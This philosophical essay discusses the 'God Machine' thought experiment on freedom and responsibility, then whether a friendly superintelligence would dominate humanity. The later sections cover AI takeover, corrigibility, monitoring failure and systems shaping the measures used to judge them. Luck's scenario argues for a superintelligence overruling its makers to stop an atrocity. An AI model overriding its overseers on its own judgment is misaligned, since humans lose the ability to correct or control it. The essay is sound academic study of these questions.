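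His next example concerns seriously ill people who hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if the pain becomes unbearable. Suppose the God Machine replaces the tablets with sugar pills. Many of these people will die naturally without ever taking them, comforted until the end by the belief that they had a way out. Finally, Harris imagines that the machine removes his ability to speak Italian while he sleeps. If he dies before he next has reason to speak it, has he lost nothing?

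He has clearly lost something. Having an ability means that a person would succeed if she tried, so she can lose it even when she doesn't try. The same goes for freedom, in the sense of having options. A woman whose passport has been cancelled has fewer options than her neighbour, even if both spend the rest of their lives at home.

But Harris is partly attacking a view that Persson and Savulescu don't hold. They claimed that the man in the locked room stayed freely, not that he was free to leave, and they said outright that the nurse with the mechanism in her brain isn't free to decide to act immorally. Harris's examples show that unnoticed losses are real, but not that a person needs alternatives to be responsible for what she does. The woman who stays at home with a useless passport is still responsible for missing her sister's wedding abroad if she never intended to go.

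As long as the machine stays idle, people who refrain from murder are therefore responsible for refraining, because their own reasons explain what they did. But none of them is free to do otherwise, because that freedom depends on what would happen if they tried. Harris is right about freedom, and Persson and Savulescu are right about responsibility, though Widerker's problem remains.

This leaves open how bad the loss of freedom is. Harris chose options that people have good reason to value, since travel, a language and control over one's own death can all matter a great deal in a person's life. His examples would be much less moving if the government had secretly taken away a woman's ability to torture children.

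### When the machine acts

A person isn't responsible for a decision if the machine intervenes to produce it. Suppose the nurse is about to choose the overdose and the machine changes her mind. She puts down the syringe, but she deserves no credit for sparing her patient, since the decision came from the machine.

If the machine acted just after the nurse decided to kill her patient, she may also deserve blame, like an assassin whose gun jams. But nobody will ever blame her, because her colleagues never knew what she had decided and she may not remember it herself. She can't feel ashamed, apologise to the patient or ask to move to another ward. People who come close to a terrible act and are horrified by it sometimes change their lives, and the nurse loses that chance when the machine saves the patient.

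Young raises a related problem for everyone living under the machine. They seem unable to justify praising themselves or others for not committing terrible acts, because nobody notices when the machine intervenes. A man who walks away from a fight can't tell whether he or the machine ended it.

Savulescu and Persson could reply that the machine almost never acts in 2050, so someone who commits no grave crime is very probably right to credit himself. This is a good answer for most people, who don't expect praise for not killing anyone. It helps less for a man who once nearly killed his wife and has spent ten years learning to control his temper. He wants to know whether he has changed, and with the machine running, his ten peaceful years are no longer good evidence that he has.

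### Whether autonomy needs evil options

Raz thinks autonomy requires morally acceptable options but not immoral ones, because autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. In *The Morality of Freedom* he says he thinks wrongdoing reflects worse on a person who chose it autonomously than on one who did the same wrong without autonomy. If autonomy made every act a little better, a freely chosen murder would have some merit, and Raz thinks it has none.

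Wall's example of Gauguin leaving his family makes Raz's view doubtful for some lesser wrongs, but the God Machine prevents only much graver acts. For those acts, Raz's view is very plausible.

Michael Hauskeller disagrees in his 2017 article *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* He discusses Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, who leads a gang that robs, beats and rapes people. The government gives Alex a drug and shows him violent films until just thinking about violence makes him sick. He stops hurting people, but the prison chaplain protests that he can no longer make a moral choice. Hauskeller thinks the chaplain has a point. Alex behaves better, but he hasn't become a good man, because being good requires being able to be bad. The treatment has therefore destroyed something valuable, even though his former victims are better off.

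The philosopher John Danaher criticized this argument in 2018. He objects that Hauskeller treats moral freedom as good in itself. Danaher thinks it is more likely to be a kind of catalyst, which makes good acts better and bad acts worse but has no value of its own. He also sees reasons to doubt that moral enhancement takes moral freedom away.

Danaher's first criticism fits Raz's view of freely chosen murders, but it could also be used against the God Machine. If freedom makes good acts better, billions of people who refrain from murder might be doing something less valuable once they no longer have a choice. Frankfurt's argument answers this objection, because these people still refrain for their own reasons while the machine stays idle, so their restraint keeps most or all of its value. The second criticism applies better to John and his apple than to the God Machine, since Persson and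 Savulescu themselves admit that the machine undermines freedom.

Alex is also an imperfect model for people under the God Machine. His treatment makes him ill, leaves him unable to defend himself and ruins the music he loves. The machine would do none of this. But Alex knows what the government has done to him, so he can hate it, complain about it and tell a journalist. A person whose mind the machine has changed doesn't know it, so she sees nothing to complain about.

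Raz's view of evil options doesn't make the machine acceptable by his standards, because he thought autonomy also requires independence from manipulation. He held that manipulation wrongs a person by distorting how she reaches her decisions, even if it leaves all her options open. Changing someone's mind by remote control is a very clear case of this. A wall around the victim would remove the same option without interfering with the murderer's thoughts, so by Raz's standards it would take nothing valuable from him, while the machine would take away his independence.

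The machine also weakens one of Raz's reasons for limiting what governments may do. He opposed using criminal law against immoral acts that harm nobody, partly because prison keeps a man from his job, his family and nearly everything else he values, as well as from the immoral act. A machine that could remove only the bad option would avoid this problem, so a government could argue that using it to stop harmless vices takes nothing of value from people. Savulescu and Persson avoid this conclusion by holding that interference is always bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. That restriction protects people more than Raz's claim about evil options does.

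### Whether the machine makes sense

Young also questions whether the machine is intelligible, given the usual view that an intention to act comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a man intends to shoot his business partner because he wants him dead and believes that shooting him will kill him.

Suppose the machine removes only the intention. The man is standing outside his partner's house at midnight with a loaded gun. He still wants his partner dead and still believes that shooting his partner would kill him, but he has decided not to shoot and has no idea why. The same desire and belief will probably produce the same intention a few seconds later, and the machine will have to remove it again, possibly over and over until morning.

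To send him home, the machine would have to change more. It could weaken his hatred or make him forget the plan, as Persson and Savulescu suggest. But he has been planning this for months. He bought the gun, wrote a letter to his children and told a friend. If the machine erases all those memories, he'll still find the letter in his desk, and his friend will ask what happened. The machine would have to alter the friend's memory too, or give the man a false explanation. This undermines the claim that the machine interferes only a little, though it doesn't prove that the machine is impossible. To prevent a planned murder, it would have to rewrite a large part of someone's mental life, even if a tiny adjustment might be enough to stop a sudden rage.

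The machine could avoid the muddle by acting much earlier and removing the idea of murder as soon as it appeared. Young sees an advantage in this for the victim too. If the machine waits until the last moment, a man may find himself facing a knife. He knows that nobody can commit murder any more, so he has no good reason to be afraid, and he might feel as he would at a horror film. But he would also learn that the person holding the knife wants him dead, which would change their relationship. However, acting early would mean changing the minds of many people who would never have committed murder, since most people who briefly wish someone dead do nothing about it.

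Savulescu and Persson suggest that the "Freedom Lover", who wants to be completely free of the machine's interference, can enrol on a moral enhancement course so that she never wants to do anything the machine would stop. Young questions her reasons for enrolling, and whether the course could give her complete freedom while the machine is still running. The course would reduce how often the machine acts on her, but she would still be constrained even if she no longer wanted to do what it prevents. Sparrow (2014), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, argues that people may be unfree even under a machine that intervenes only when they choose to act immorally.

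### Lists that no assembly can change

Harris asked who would regulate, challenge or review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could do so regularly. It would decide borderline cases, and if people started committing some permitted act very often, the case for preventing that act would grow stronger. But the assembly couldn't change the list of permanently banned acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, or the list of permanently allowed ones. If members were about to vote to move an act off either list, the machine would change their minds.

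Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy but defend it by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes. Their example is Hitler, who they say was democratically elected in 1933. President Hindenburg actually appointed him chancellor, and the Nazis had never won a majority in a free election, though millions had voted for them. A permanent list might have protected the people Hitler's government later murdered.

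Many democracies already prevent some of their laws from being changed. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. A politician who opposes this rule can still speak against it, propose an amendment, and lose in court, and her supporters can see that she lost and why. Under the God Machine, she would find when she rose to speak that she now agreed with the rule. Both she and her supporters would think she had changed her own mind.

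Raz's reasoning about individuals could extend to whole societies. If a man loses nothing of value when he can't torture, perhaps a nation loses nothing of value when it can't legalise torture. This is persuasive as long as everyone agrees on what the list means, but people disagree deeply about who counts as an innocent person. Whoever writes the list will settle for every later generation whether a ban on killing the innocent covers a foetus, and whether it allows the captain to seal the flooding compartment. They will also settle whether it protects pigs, since the story's original threshold refers to sentient beings and, read literally, might include them.

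Later generations would also lose the usual way of finding out that the list was wrong. When an assembly debates a law freely and keeps it, that is some evidence that the law is reasonable, but unanimous support is no evidence if the machine has changed the mind of everyone who was about to vote against the law. Historians couldn't count how many members had come close to voting for a change. Rich feared that people might stop noticing a law that nobody can break. With this machine, they might notice the law, examine it carefully and approve of it because the machine made them.

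The list of acts allowed forever would make the machine less frightening. Persson and Savulescu give no examples, but free speech and religious practice would be natural choices. Allowing these acts permanently would keep a majority from using the machine against dissidents, which an ordinary constitution can't guarantee. It is also the scheme's best protection against a slippery slope, one of Young's objections. However, the assembly could still have the machine prevent more and more of the acts that are on neither list, and Persson and Savulescu's rule about frequent acts would encourage this. But an act doesn't become worse because more people do it, and illegal strikes and protests often spread because many people have come to think the law is unfair.

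Harris also doubts that the machine would stick to its instructions. He argues that a machine able to make fine moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and might reach strange conclusions. For example, it might decide that beauty and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be blind and unable to feel desire, without knowing what they were missing. Such a machine would no longer share its makers' values, so the example isn't an objection to one that works as intended. But it is a reason not to make the lists irrevocable, because a machine that reinterpreted "torture" or "innocent" could also stop the assembly from correcting it.

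The assembly could review the machine properly only if the machine did not interfere with its members' minds. The members could then hear evidence, change their minds for their own reasons and correct mistakes in both lists. But they could also vote to allow the killing of a hated minority, which Persson and Savulescu wanted to rule out.

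## A superintelligence that shares our values but could overrule us

The God Machine prevents harm by changing people's minds. A superintelligence that shared humanity's values might hardly ever need to do that or interfere in any other way. People could go on voting, arguing and making bad decisions about marriage because the system chose not to stop them, although it could.

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, on what might happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who take this prospect seriously try to work out how to make such a system friendly, so that it keeps caring about people's interests however powerful it becomes. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even complete success would leave people unfree:

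1. A person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have that power over everyone, because it could outwit any attempt to limit it.
3. Its kindness would affect how it used the power, but wouldn't take the power away.
4. So people would be unfree under even the kindest superintelligence, like the pets of a good owner.

A dog with a good owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Most writers on superintelligence accept that such a system could defeat human attempts to control it. They mainly dispute whether freedom requires that nobody be able to overrule us, and whether losing freedom in this sense would be bad.

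### Freedom as the absence of a master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who revived it from ancient Rome. Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on his master's will however lenient the master was. Suppose a slave has a kind owner who lets him go where he likes and never gives him an order. Pettit thinks this slave is still not free, because everything he does depends on his owner's permission. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes.

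Simpson (2017) recounts two more of Pettit's examples in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. A rider lets a horse choose its own path but keeps hold of the reins. A doorkeeper leaves every door open for a visitor but can shut any of them whenever he likes. The horse and the visitor are unobstructed only because the rider and the doorkeeper choose not to stop them.

Pettit calls this dependence domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for criticising the government dominates her political speech, even if he has let her say what she likes at every election.

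Pettit's serious complaint concerns the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. His eyeball test requires the law to protect these choices well enough for people to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test doesn't depend on how anyone feels, since a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her. Someone may also learn years later that a neighbour could have ruined her at any time, and realise she had been less free than she thought. The neighbour must have known about his power, though, because Pettit thinks an agent that doesn't know it can interfere isn't really able to.

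A superintelligence would certainly know its own strength. On this theory, it could dominate people who had never heard of it.

### Interference that people control

Pettit doesn't object to all interference. In an example that Simpson describes, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and she promises to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When he begs for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but she is following his instructions. If she made him wait a day out of spite, or because she had decided it was best for him, she would be dominating him, even though her refusal might look the same.

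Pettit similarly argues that laws, though they interfere with everyone, don't dominate citizens who have an equal share of control over the government. Voting alone doesn't give them that control, because a strong government might hold elections only as long as it liked the results. Citizens must also be ready to protest, to disobey and in the end to revolt. Pettit even holds that imprisonment need not take away a person's freedom. Simpson considers this remark the best evidence for critics who think the theory misdescribes freedom.

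For Pettit, the control must come from outside the powerful party. A slave-owner's conscience doesn't count, because he could act against it at any time. Pettit makes one exception, for an internal obstacle that leaves someone unable to act. A severe phobia of water, for example, can leave a man unable to enter anyone's swimming pool.

### Why kindness doesn't satisfy Sparrow

One defence of a friendly superintelligence is that it might interfere only when this served people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A better defence is that the system might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and then carry out their decisions, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow thinks this has some merit but doesn't fully answer his objection.

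In his view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept and must lose their power if they fail to convince them. A superintelligence could explain its decisions to anyone who asked. But citizens' last resort against a government is to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that resisted.

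Sparrow also expects people to fail the eyeball test. They would try to please the system, much as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and they would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. This prediction is less convincing if the system's values really match theirs. Flattering a slave-owner makes sense because he can take offence or have a favourite, but a system that cared equally about everyone would treat the flatterer and the critic alike. People who were sure of this would have no reason to flatter it, though others might do so just in case.

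The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers a different reason to doubt that a machine could be anyone's master. He thinks the main evil in slavery is subordination, or being another person's inferior. Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual beneath a collective body such as a state, though the officials who run the state may be her superiors. If machines are like states in this respect, a superintelligence could not subordinate anyone, though the people instructing it could.

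Pettit answers with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. Pettit says that if subordination were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to have goodwill and perhaps regret his power. But Nora would still need his permission, which is a good reason to care about power as well as rank. It is also unclear whether Kolodny's point extends to machines, because a superintelligence that talked to people, remembered them and made its own decisions might have more in common with Torvald than with a government department.

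### Whether a good dominator would be bad

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts much of Sparrow's reasoning but doubts his conclusion. Luck thinks a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, but that this might not be bad if the right kind of agent did it. Luck doesn't claim that building such a superintelligence would be good, and isn't especially confident that it would be the right kind of agent.

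Luck restates Sparrow's argument as advice about what to want. People should want to be free, so they should want nothing to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should want it not to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, understood as an agent at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the superintelligence. God could interfere whenever he chose, and nobody could remove him or deal with him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist.

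This conclusion will trouble people who hope that God exists, including some who don't believe in him. Others will accept it easily. Harris, who thought he would not wish to give up freedom even to survive, might well be one of them. The comparison shows what else people must accept if they accept Sparrow's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Luck then argues against the idea that people should want complete freedom. In Luck's example, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows decadent and frightened, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, the system can't act against its makers' interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In another, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the system dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want to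 be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons.

The story shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth some domination. But by the time the system steps in, its values no longer match the population's, so the story is about a system with better values than its makers. Readers also know that the system is right, but people living through these events would know only that a machine had overruled them for reasons it considered good.

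Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't raise children without some power to interfere at will, and that removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy. This is a case of acceptable domination, but children grow up, and a teacher or a court can step in if a parent is cruel. Luck accepts that adults differ from children and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

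### Whether only the probability of interference matters

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's view of freedom. As Simpson explains their position, a theory on which freedom depends on the probability of interference over time can capture everything valuable in Pettit's view. On such a theory, the kind owner's slave is less free than other people because owners often change their minds, die or go bankrupt. If his owner has a 1 per cent chance of turning cruel each year, the chance of this happening within thirty years is about 26 per cent.

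If a superintelligence had one chance in a million each year of turning on people, someone who lived under it for eighty years would face a total risk of about 0.008 per cent. Most people face much greater risks from other drivers. On the probability view, she would lose almost no freedom, and might well gain some if the system also protected her from violence. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free.

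Pettit replies that a powerful agent is a concern both because it might interfere with people and because they are under its power, and that the second concern remains however unlikely interference becomes. In earlier work, which Simpson quotes, he also argued that nobody can become free by "cozying up to the powerful". If only the probability of interference mattered, a slave could make himself freer by grovelling until his owner was in a good mood. Supporters of the probability view can answer that grovelling requires the slave to give something up. He can't both speak his mind and stay safe, just as the mugger's victim can't keep both his wallet and his safety.

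This answer works well for the slave, but it can't explain what is wrong under a system that needs no flattery. The two theories do disagree about that case, since something is still missing on Pettit's theory and almost nothing is on the probability view. Simpson worries that the debate may stagnate at this point, with each side describing the same fact in its own way. "She will not interfere, but she could" suggests Pettit's conclusion, while "She could interfere, but she will not" suggests his critics'.

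Some writers in Pettit's tradition also treat risk as relevant to freedom. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) holds that people are unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference. She argues, with qualifications, that members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers are unfree because they believe they are. If she is right, people who sincerely feared a harmless superintelligence might lose some freedom because of that fear.

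The probability view also has trouble with risks that everyone shares. Suppose a million slaves each have a different kind owner, and each owner has a 1 per cent chance of turning cruel this year. About ten thousand slaves will suffer, and some may escape to a kinder household. Now suppose one system rules all million people and has the same 1 per cent chance of turning cruel. Each person's risk is unchanged, but if the system turns cruel, everyone suffers at once and has nowhere to escape to. A theory based only on each person's chance of interference would imply that the two societies are equally free, even though most people would much rather live in the first.

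Another problem is that a figure like one in a million would be a guess. A person can judge a slave-owner partly by how other owners have behaved, but nobody has watched a superintelligence for thirty years.

### Simpson's three masters

Simpson agrees with much of this criticism, but his main objection is that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, each too weak to control him alone, though any two could do it together. One master wants to attack him, and the other two refuse to help her. The slave depends on their refusal. Now suppose the first master becomes kind too. Only her intentions have changed, and on Pettit's theory kind intentions don't make anyone free, so the three masters together still dominate him.

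Everyone is in a similar position, because enough people acting together could overpower anyone. Simpson gives the example of Dalits in rural India, a group at the bottom of the caste system. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for drawing water from wells that upper castes also used. If every villager in one place came to reject caste completely, a Dalit there could fill his bucket without thinking of danger. But only his neighbours' consciences would keep them from attacking him, and on Pettit's theory conscience doesn't count as a check on their power.

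A government could protect a person from domination by others, but then someone has to restrain the government. Pettit gives this job to the citizens, acting together. If they are strong enough to resist the government, they could also crush any one of them, and if they aren't, the government dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's decency.

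If the villagers' consciences can be enough to make their neighbour free, perhaps a superintelligence's good values can be enough to make people free too.

Lovett and Pettit reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that Simpson's argument fails. Pettit bases his own answer on the distinction between an agent that has power over someone and the mere possibility of such an agent. In his example, the hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in telling her to get out. If they don't know this, no group has power over her yet, although one might soon form.

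His reply is persuasive for a crowd of strangers but less so for the three masters, who surely know what they could do together. A superintelligence would not need anyone's help. It would be an existing agent that knew its own power, so it would dominate people even on Pettit's narrower account.

If Simpson is right, people need some other reason to distinguish a decent machine from decent neighbours, and rough equality provides one. A villager who joins a mob today may need protection from a mob next year. A mob also has to persuade many people before it can act, and any of them may refuse, warn the victim or call the police. A superintelligence would need nothing from the people it protected and would have nobody to persuade, so only its good values would restrain it.

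### A system that cannot interfere

Sparrow names one way to preserve freedom, which is to make the system unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably by designing it so that it could never want to. A system that simply never wants to harm anyone isn't enough, because it could still harm people if it wanted to.

He doubts that anyone could build such a system. A superintelligence might get around any limit its makers imposed. If it couldn't form certain desires, it might not count as an agent or as truly intelligent. Luck thinks this last doubt is exaggerated. A normal person can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent.

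Luck's example also shows how hard it is to separate "cannot" from "will not". A decent woman has the strength to hurt a child but could never bring herself to do it. By Pettit's standard, this might count as a disabling obstacle, like a phobia, or as an ordinary conscience. Whether the power to interfere exists depends on how firmly the obstacle is fixed and who could change it. If the system could rewrite its own motives, or a company could change them with an update, the power would still exist.

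Sparrow points out a serious drawback to fixing the system's motives permanently. If the designers misunderstood people's interests, or if those interests later changed, the system would go on serving the wrong ones. Leaving the motives open to change would let people correct this, but whoever could change them would have power over everyone else.

Limiting what the system can do is more promising than limiting what it can want. A speed governor has no will, so it can't dominate a driver, though the officials who set the limit might. Simpson thinks people can never protect each other without relying on someone's will, but suggests that machines might one day protect people without it. But a machine needn't be very clever to dominate people. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards who follow a few ready-made plans, such as one for when a current carries a swimmer out to sea. They would still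 dominate people at the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A protective machine would therefore need fixed, narrow rules and limited equipment. A system that had to foresee and stop nearly all serious harm could hardly work within such limits.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions another possibility, in which several AI systems build institutions that limit one another's power over people. Each system might then be unable to do harm while the others were watching. But all of them together still could, so Simpson's problem of the three masters would return, with much stronger masters.

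### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. When he does beg, they pull the ropes tighter. They are stronger than he is at that moment, but they aren't his masters, because they are following his original orders.

People might bind themselves to a superintelligence in the same way. A nation could vote in peacetime for a system that would refuse to launch the nation's missiles during a crisis. If the president then ordered a launch and the system refused, it would be carrying out the nation's own earlier decision, like the friend who keeps the key. If this argument is right, a superintelligence could overrule people without dominating them.

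Both stories take for granted that the restraint will end. Ulysses needs the ropes only until the ship has passed the Sirens, and if his crew had kept him tied up for the rest of the voyage, he would have been their prisoner. The drinker gets his key back after 24 hours. A nation would also need a way to end the arrangement, perhaps by holding two votes a year apart so that nobody could cancel it in a panic.

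The nation would also need a way to make the system keep its promise. If the friend refuses to return the key, the drinker can call a locksmith or smash the cabinet. Nobody would have a similar way to override a superintelligence that refused to step down. Advance consent therefore removes domination only while people can enforce the terms, and Sparrow's second premise is that they couldn't.

Ulysses also bound only himself, whereas a national vote would bind the people who voted against the system and children born later, who had no part in the decision. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can amend them or, as a last resort, rebel.

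### Rost's six tests

Limiting a superintelligence to a small constitutional role seems a natural way to get its help without being ruled by it. Rost (2026) examines this idea in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one specified area, such as checking that countries follow a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals. He also assumes that it honestly tries to do its job, so any problems he finds can't be blamed on bad aims.

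He applies six tests, and treats failing any one of them as enough to make a proposal inadequate.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system have a right to govern, for instance because it can give reasons that citizens can assess? | Fails, and better institutions cannot repair it |
| Accountability | Must it explain its actions, and can someone penalise it for bad ones? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
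| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and constrain what it does? | Fails, and better institutions cannot repair it |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't manage? | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

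The system fails on subsidiarity because its success would tempt people to give it more work. A parliament that saw it settle fishing disputes well might put it in charge of water rights next, and a pandemic might lead people to extend its role to public health. Rost thinks independent judges could help enforce its limits. The system also fails on resilience because everything in its area would depend on it, so he suggests using several systems that check each other.

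People can often reduce a human institution's domination over them by changing its rules or replacing its staff. A superintelligence's domination would come from the gap in ability between it and people, which no change of rules can close. Rost thinks political philosophers would need new accounts of what it means for people to control something that far outperforms them, and of what makes rulers legitimate when nobody else can follow their reasoning.

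He also argues that checks that normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but members of parliament can still question its governor and judge whether inflation is under control, and politicians can appoint a different governor. These checks all depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work, so they would all weaken at once if nobody could judge a superintelligence's work.

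The result may seem predetermined, since Rost's tests come from theories that assume rulers and ruled have similar minds, and he applies them to a very different mind. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for courts, banks and regulators, so not everything fails them. That is a fair defence of the tests as a whole. But his verdict on non-domination follows almost directly from the assumption that the system far exceeds its overseers, so it restates Sparrow's second premise more than it supports it. He more usefully shows that a narrow legal mandate doesn't solve the problem by itself.

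### Contesting a decision that nobody understands

People already live with official decisions that they can't examine. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, although the developer kept the program's workings secret. The court required warnings about its limits. Rost calls the problem of secret workings opacity, and in principle disclosure would solve it. Incomprehensibility is worse, because nobody could follow the reasoning even if everyone could see every step.

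Someone who can't understand the reasoning behind a decision can still judge it by its results. A patient who knows nothing about how a drug works can still notice that her rash is getting worse. Raz's theory of authority allows for this. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could check this from its record without understanding its methods.

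Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but he sees two obstacles. First, the system's actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them. Suppose it closes a port for a month to prevent a war, and no war happens. The dockers who lost a month's wages can't tell whether the closure prevented one. Second, the system might also be able to anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

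People can also block a decision without understanding it. A jury of ordinary citizens could have the power to stop any action by the system that affected a basic liberty. Keeping this control would mean that the jurors sometimes blocked a wise decision because they didn't understand the reasons for it. Other AI systems could explain the arguments to them, but the jurors would then have to trust the explanations.

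A jury's veto works only if the system can't get around it. If the system could ignore the jurors, or talk any twelve people into anything, the veto would be a formality. Understanding less than the system makes people worse at using their control, but they have no control at all if the system can overrule them. So the gap in power matters more than the gap in understanding, even though the gap in understanding causes much of the gap in power.

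### If daily life stays the same

Bales distinguishes three losses that powerful AI systems could bring. People could be dominated, they could lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work, or humanity could lose its influence over where civilisation goes. Sparrow's argument concerns only domination, and it applies even if the other two never happen. Bales notes that some people would deny that power takes anything from anyone if it is never used.

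If the system left daily life alone, a woman choosing between two jobs would still have both options, and her choice would decide where she worked. Humanity's influence over its own future is less certain. Parliaments would still pass laws, but only those the system was willing to leave in place. If it never objected, nobody could tell how much it would have allowed.

Sharing our values would not stop a superintelligence from dominating us in Pettit's sense, because he defines domination by what the system is able to do, whatever it wants. Like the nurse with the idle mechanism in her brain, people could act entirely for their own reasons and still lack the freedom to act otherwise. But shared values would remove much of what makes ordinary domination miserable. A slave with a kind owner still has to watch the owner's moods, and may be sold when the owner dies. A system with stable values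 would not have moods or pass its power to heirs. If people could be certain that its values would last, they would have little reason to fear the system or defer to it.

People would still have no remedy if they were wrong about the system's values. Those values might drift, or people's own values might change while the system's stayed the same. In most years, an ordinary person would notice no loss from this. The lack of a remedy matters much more to a society deciding whether to hand over the power, because it couldn't reverse the decision or fully check the values it was relying on.

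Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A society that otherwise expected to destroy itself could reasonably agree, but one that was already fairly safe and wanted fewer burglaries would give up its only means of correcting the system in return for very little.

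## A helper that makes every choice turn out well

A superintelligence that never overruled anyone could still help people constantly. It might steer a job offer towards a woman who needed work, or arrange for her to meet a future business partner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that she could lose control of her life this way. Even if she and the helper want the same things, its help can be so thorough that what happens to her no longer depends on what she does.

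Yudkowsky defines helping someone as pushing her future in roughly the same direction she is pushing it, towards outcomes she prefers. Human helpers always leave her plenty to do. A friend can get her a job interview, for example, but can't make the manager like her. A superintelligence might arrange every step, which would leave nothing for her own efforts to change.

Yudkowsky separates this problem from a psychological one, in which people stop trying because they trust the helper to rescue them. Some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund can still work, but has little reason to. A helper could keep people working by pretending that it wouldn't rescue them, but Yudkowsky notes that this didn't go well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. He also objects to the lie because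 he wants to steer his own life, not just believe that he does.

### A gift of 250 dollars

In Yudkowsky's example, an extremely powerful AI predicts that a person will earn 999,750 dollars. It gives her 250 dollars so that she will have at least 1,000,000, and she earns the rest. He compares this AI with one that gives her 1,000,000 dollars outright and leaves her to earn what she can.

Yudkowsky thinks the AI that gives 250 dollars interferes more, even though it looks much less intrusive. To see why, let *x* be the amount she earns on her own and *F* the amount she ends up with.

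- Top-up: whenever *x* is below 1,000,000, the AI adds the difference, so *F* = *x* + (1,000,000 − *x*) = 1,000,000.
- Flat gift: the AI adds 1,000,000 whatever she earns, so *F* = *x* + 1,000,000.
- Low minimum: this policy is an addition to Yudkowsky's example. The AI guarantees her only 30,000 and gives nothing if she earns more, so *F* is whichever is larger, *x* or 30,000.

| Her own earnings (dollars) | Final sum with the top-up | Final sum with the flat gift | Final sum with the low minimum (not in Yudkowsky's essay) |
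|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 |
| 999,750 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,750 | 999,750 |

With the top-up, she would have the same million whether she worked hard for years or stayed in bed, while with the flat gift she would keep every dollar she earned on top of the million. Yudkowsky writes that the AI giving the flat gift, which is four thousand times as large as the 250 dollars, "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

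With the low minimum, her choices stop affecting the total only if she earns less than 30,000. Above that, the AI gives nothing, and the difference between 500,000 and 999,750 depends entirely on what she does. But the low minimum and the top-up follow the same formula with different numbers, so how much either limits the effect of a person's choices depends on what that person could earn without it. A cleaner who could earn at most 25,000 would end up with 30,000 whether or not she worked. Governments create the same problem when they withdraw a dollar of benefit for every dollar a claimant earns. If they withdrew fifty cents instead, the claimant would gain from every hour she worked. One reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested an unconditional income for everyone, which is a modest flat gift.

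The psychological problem is worse with the flat gift than with the guarantee. A woman who has received a million dollars can still add to it, but like the child with the trust fund, she has less reason to. A guarantee of $30,000 leaves most people with good reasons to work.

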